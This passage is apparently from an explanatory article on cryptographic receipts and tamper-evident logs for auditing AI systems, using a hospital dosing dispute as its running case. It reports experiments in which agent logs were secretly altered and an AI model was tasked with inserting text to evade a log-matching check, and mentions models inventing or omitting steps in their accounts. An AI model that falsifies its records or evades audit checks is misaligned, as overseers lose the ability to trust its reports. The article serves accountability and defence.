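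Schmalbach's "route receipt" covers a different failure, in which the system sends the question by an unexpected path. The receipt lists the model the customer requested and the one that answered, whether the system fell back to a substitute, which tools it used, and whether a safety control intervened. It also records what did not happen, such as "no fallback". A route receipt for the nurse's question could show that the system had sent it through a backup service that wasn't connected to the filter.

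Both formats are still proposals. Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn wrote the first outside program to check records in AIREP's current version, and it agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. Nobody outside the project has yet tested a system that produces such records together with one that checks them.

Several advocates of receipts sell them. GLACIS publishes an open format called OVERT alongside its commercial product. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, describes a format from the company Cyntrisec that links receipts to hardware attestation. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, lists others from ScopeBlind, Nivalto and Attested Intelligence, which has applied for a patent. Figuera points out that in all three designs the signing happens on equipment that the AI system's operator may control. (Figuera's own format, Sello, avoids this but has no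 users yet.)

### Storage that neither side can rewrite

If the receipts sit in an ordinary database, an engineer can change "filter off" to "filter on". A hash chain makes such changes visible.

1. The system calculates the hash of the first receipt.
2. It copies that hash into the second receipt, then calculates the hash of the second receipt with the copied hash inside it.
3. It does the same for every later receipt.

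If someone changes receipt 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in receipt 501. But an engineer with access to the whole log can recalculate every later hash in seconds, and the forged chain will look valid. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash.

The outsider also needs to know how many receipts there were. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a safety layer for assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its hash chain passes the check even if someone deletes the latest entries or empties the log.

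Checking one receipt in a chain can mean going through thousands of others, which may concern other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes every receipt, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that the nurse's receipt is one of 100,000, the supplier provides that receipt and 17 hashes, one for each level of the tree. An expert combines them in order and should get the root. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that RFC 9162, an existing specification for public logs, also defines a short proof that a newer log still contains everything in an older one.

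The supplier would send the root and the number of receipts to an outside witness every night, and the witness would sign and date them. If the supplier later altered that day's receipts, the root would change. The supplier could still show one root to the witness and another to the hospital, so the witness and the hospital should compare what they received. Abak warns that a dishonest witness could sign both roots. Using two unrelated witnesses reduces that risk.

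### Keys that do not let either side forge receipts

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 simulated attempts to tamper with a log by editing, deleting, reordering and forging entries. The log's checks caught every attempt, but the simulated attackers didn't have the log's key. The log used keyed hashes, so the same secret key both creates an entry and checks it. A supplier that held the key could rewrite the whole log. If the supplier gave the hospital the key to check entries, the hospital could rewrite the log too.

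Public-key signatures solve half of this, because the hospital can check a signature without being able to make one. An early version of AIREP allowed keyed hashes, but the current version requires public-key signatures. The supplier could still sign a false receipt, but keeping the filter's signing key inside a TEE prevents that.

Figuera's Sello gives the signing key to the outside service that an AI agent uses. The service signs a receipt for what it received, so the agent's operator cannot forge one. This suits an agent that orders medicines, because the pharmacy can sign for each order. It doesn't help with the nurse's question, which only the hospital and the supplier handled. In that case, the hospital's gateway (the program through which all its questions pass) should sign each question, and the filter should sign its decision on that question. Neither the hospital nor the supplier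 could then produce a complete record alone.

### Completeness

Every receipt in a log can be genuine while the one that matters is missing, just as Copilot's audit log lacked the names of files. Zhao proves that reading the log more carefully cannot fix this. Suppose that on one night the supplier answers 1,000 questions and filters them all. On another, it filters the same 1,000 questions but also answers the nurse's question without the filter and doesn't record it. The two logs are identical, so any method that relies on the log alone must give the same verdict for both nights, and that verdict could be wrong for one of them. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't help, because they protect only the entries that the supplier submits.

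In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They gave one such program a hash chain, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times. Another widely used program, SWE-agent, left gaps without interference. When a model sent a request for several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected it and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 records looked complete.

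An expert who reads the log closely may not do much better than the hash chain. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Readers need something outside the log to compare it with.

The hospital's gateway should number each question before sending it to the supplier, so that a missing receipt leaves a gap in the sequence. If receipts 48,212 and 48,214 exist, somebody must explain what happened to 48,213. If the supplier's filter assigned the numbers instead, a question that bypassed the filter would never get one, and there would be no gap. The supplier could still claim that a question never arrived, like the recipients of ordinary post in Hart and Moore's model. To rule that out, the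 supplier's system should sign an acknowledgement as soon as each question arrives, before the model answers.

A related scheme in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) issues exactly one receipt each time a model uses a tool, then compares the receipts with the model's account of what it did. The comparison can reveal that the model invented or left out a step. It would not reveal an omission by the company running the model, because that company's software issues the receipts.

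Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the agent's software, recording its traffic with the model and the programs it started. They then checked each log against the other to look for events that the agent's log had omitted or invented. With the matching rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside log needed to be only about 8% larger than the records it checked.

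They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert statements that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix then stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, though the stricter check wrongly flagged two of 21 genuine records from one program.

The hospital could compare its gateway's log with the supplier's receipts every night, using the request numbers. It should also send its own nightly root to the witness, because the supplier has no more reason to trust the hospital's log than the hospital has to trust the supplier's. Matching can show that a receipt is missing, but not that a receipt is true, because the gateway has no access to the supplier's internal system. Dai and colleagues found the same limit when they made an agent's software give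 the model a false test result. The log of traffic with the model recorded the false result as it was sent. Only the log of running programs, which included the test's real exit code, showed that the result was false.

**Refusing answers without receipts.** The gateway could withhold each answer until it has checked that the receipt is valid. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) analyses such a protocol and proves that an honest customer's software will reject any answer that doesn't match its record unless someone breaks the cryptography. The hospital would also hold the receipt before the nurse read the answer, so the supplier could not lose it later.

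Under this rule, a fault in the receipt system would leave the nurse without an answer even if the model and the filter were both working. The hospital would probably want an emergency override that records who used it. The rule also doesn't cover answers that bypass the gateway, such as those on a nurse's own phone.

For questions about medicines, refusing answers that lack a receipt seems the best of these remedies, because an omission would then cause a visible outage instead of going unnoticed. This still relies on the gateway's numbering to stop the supplier from attaching an old receipt to a new question. Matching is more useful for agents that act on other systems, where there may be no single answer to hold back.

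The organisation that stores the receipts can also withhold some. Figuera notes that if a log's operator returns only ten of 20 receipts, each of the ten will pass every check. The customer can download the entire log, send receipts to several logs, or ask the operator to sign a statement that the list is complete. If the questions were numbered, the hospital would notice the missing ten immediately.

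### Receipts lost in a crash

An honest supplier can lose a receipt if its computer sends an answer and then crashes before saving the record. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (August 2026) measured how preventing this affects performance. Beshane had rebuilt the RuntimeGuard-AI system after its released prototype failed to reproduce the performance claimed in an earlier paper. The new version can either wait for confirmation that a decision has been saved before issuing the receipt, or issue the receipt immediately with a note that the record might not survive a crash.

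| Mode | Typical time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no receipt | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Receipt issued before the save is confirmed | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Receipt issued after the save is confirmed | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

Waiting makes each receipt more than 100 times slower, but a nurse would not notice 16 milliseconds. At 242 requests a second, the system could handle about 21 million a day. A supplier serving thousands of hospitals might need a separate log for each, because adding more workers to one log did not increase the number of requests it handled per second. Sealing 100,000 records into a signed Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one record was in the tree took four millionths of a second.

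These figures come from one Apple computer running one simple text-matching rule, with no network or model. Beshane says the receipts do not prove that a model ran, and do not stop a dishonest signer from keeping two versions of the log. The experiment does show that the overhead of saving receipts safely is a poor reason for a supplier not to have them.

### Why it is harder to prove that nothing happened

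One valid receipt can prove that the filter ran on the nurse's question. But to prove that no unfiltered answer reached any nurse all year, the supplier would have to account for every answer and every route by which one could have left its system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it would struggle to prove that no team anywhere in the country was secretly working on one.

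Under Zhao's rules for a verdict, a single authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim that something always happens. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any exception. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the auditor gives a verdict of "undecidable" and names the missing record.

Harack and colleagues describe three methods inspectors use. Inspectors start from declarations, because checking a declared site is easier than searching a country. They look separately for anything the other side left out of them. They also count a limited resource, such as computing power, because the more of it they account for, the less remains for secret activity.

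A hospital could do all three on a small scale. The supplier would declare every server allowed to answer the hospital's questions, and the hospital would block all others on its network and search its traffic for exceptions. If the supplier charges by the amount of text processed, the hospital could also compare the bill with the receipts. If the bill covered 10,000 answers and the receipts only 9,900, the supplier would have to explain the difference. The supplier could still hide unfiltered answers by not charging for them, so this check would make concealment only slightly more expensive.

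### Privacy and retention

The shared log should not contain patients' questions or the supplier's secrets, so the hospital can keep the text and put only its hash in the receipt. But Abak warns that an outsider can work out short or predictable text by hashing likely guesses until one matches. An ordinary computer can try millions of guesses a second, so it would soon find "Give 10 ml". The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping that number with the text. If it loses either, it can no longer prove what the nurse asked.

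Schmalbach's format protects the supplier's secrets by showing different fields to users, administrators and auditors. When the supplier hides a field, the receipt must mark it as hidden and give a reason, so that nobody mistakes a hidden field for a missing one.

The law may let the parties delete logs long before the deadline for a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, though Zhao notes that the EU adopted the postponement of these rules in July 2026. In England a party generally has six years to sue over a broken contract, and an injured child can usually sue until the age of 21. For a patient aged four, the parties would still need the receipt, the text, the deposited filter and something able to run it 17 years later.

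Storing the receipts is cheap, since a Sello receipt takes 467 bytes and a million would fit in half a gigabyte. The greater difficulty is that a signing key may leak while the receipts are being kept. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft for another format, warns that a leaked key casts doubt even on receipts from before the leak, because a forger can write any date. The witness's dated signature solves this for receipts that were included under a nightly root before the leak. Keeping patients' identifiable questions for 17 years is harder to justify, so the hospital might keep the full text only for answers that someone has reported as harmful.

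### The nurse's question again

Suppose the hospital and the supplier had agreed to all this. At 2.14 a.m. the nurse asks how much of a medicine to give a patient who weighs 16 kilograms, without mentioning the patient's age. The gateway numbers the question 48,213, and the supplier's system acknowledges it. The model drafts an answer. Version 4 of the filter gives it a score of 0.31, well below the threshold of 0.8, and signs a receipt for its release. The gateway checks the receipt and shows the answer to the nurse. The patient is four years old, and the dose in the answer is dangerous. At midnight the witness signs the roots of both logs.

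The hospital can now prove what the nurse asked and what the supplier's system replied, because the text it kept matches the hashes in the receipt. The supplier can prove that the agreed filter, set to the agreed threshold, checked this answer before release. Together, these proofs settle their original dispute without either side having to question an engineer.

An expert who runs the deposited filter on the same text should get 0.31 again. A score of 0.93 would mean that the supplier had deposited a different filter or that the program signing the receipts was faulty. The expert could also try similar questions and might find that version 4 usually misses a child when the question gives a weight but no age.

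In a US federal court, the parties would first have to authenticate the records by showing that they are what the parties say they are. Two provisions in force since 2017 let them do this with a written certificate instead of a witness in court. Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. An engineer who understood the receipt system could sign the certificate. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file if a "process of digital identification", usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original. A forensic examiner could certify the hospital's copy of its gateway log this way. The party offering the records must give its opponent written notice and a fair chance to inspect and challenge them.

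An authenticated record can still be false or incomplete. An exact copy of a log satisfies Rule 902(14) even if the log is missing an entry. The opponent can also object that the record is irrelevant or hearsay. DiMe, a digital medicine organisation, features Jennifer Shannon, co-founder of GLACIS, discussing how records that third parties can verify change what a hospital or supplier can demonstrate in court. Such records help, but a judge would still want to know who designed the system and what it could have missed.

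The judge could find that the filter existed, had the agreed settings, ran and failed to stop a dangerous answer. The parties could still argue about whether the supplier had promised a particular success rate, and whether a question that gives only a weight counts as a request for "dosing advice for children". They could also argue about whether the licence permitted the question, whether the nurse should have checked the dose, and whether that dose caused the child's injury. The receipt proves that the answer left the supplier's system, but not that the nurse read it correctly.

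If question 48,213 instead had an acknowledgement but no receipt, nobody could establish whether the filter ran, and Zhao's verdict would be "undecidable". The hospital's gateway should have withheld the answer, so either it failed or somebody used the override. The supplier might blame a crash. The contract should settle in advance who loses in such a case. A sensible rule would count a missing receipt against the supplier and missing text against the hospital, so that neither gains by losing its own evidence.

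The contract should also name the person who applies these rules. A technical expert could decide within weeks whether the receipt is valid and how the deposited filter handles the question, leaving negligence and damages to a court. The parties could draw the expert by lot and pay them as they would an auditor selected that way.

### Networks cut off from the internet

On a classified military network, the system cannot send a nightly root to an outside witness or look up whether a signing key has leaked. The customer also runs the machines, so the supplier has more reason than the customer to worry about rewritten logs.

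People who do not answer to the unit using the AI system would have to keep the record, inside the network, on a separate computer with storage that nobody can overwrite. An inspector general's office might do this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points to existing US government security controls that call for divided duties and for protecting audit records against alteration and deletion.

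The two sides could also let an officer approve the root and carry it out of the network on paper, since it is only 64 characters long. The supplier could then keep a copy. If the receipts contain random numbers, the root reveals nothing about what anyone asked. The number of receipts is more sensitive, because a sudden rise might show that an operation has begun. The inside witness could hold that number, and the officer could take out the root on a fixed schedule, however busy the network was.

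Inspectors would need to check receipts offline, so each receipt would have to come with everything required to verify it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests such bundles. In one experiment, ten requests that the system refused still left entries in its log, so an entry alone does not prove that the recipient accepted a message. The bundles would also depend on a list of leaked keys that someone has to import regularly by hand.

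A court might never see the underlying records, so an inspector with a security clearance would have to examine them and report only the verdict. Rival states would be less willing to accept each other's inspectors, so for them Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. One side would bring in its records, the centre's computers would check them against hashes it had handed over earlier, and only the result would leave the building. Harack doubts that today's protected hardware could withstand a determined attack by a major power, so the data centre would need better equipment. The Pentagon and an American supplier could start with the inspector and the sheet of paper. If the paper went out once a week, whoever controlled both the log and the inside witness could still rewrite up to seven days of receipts.
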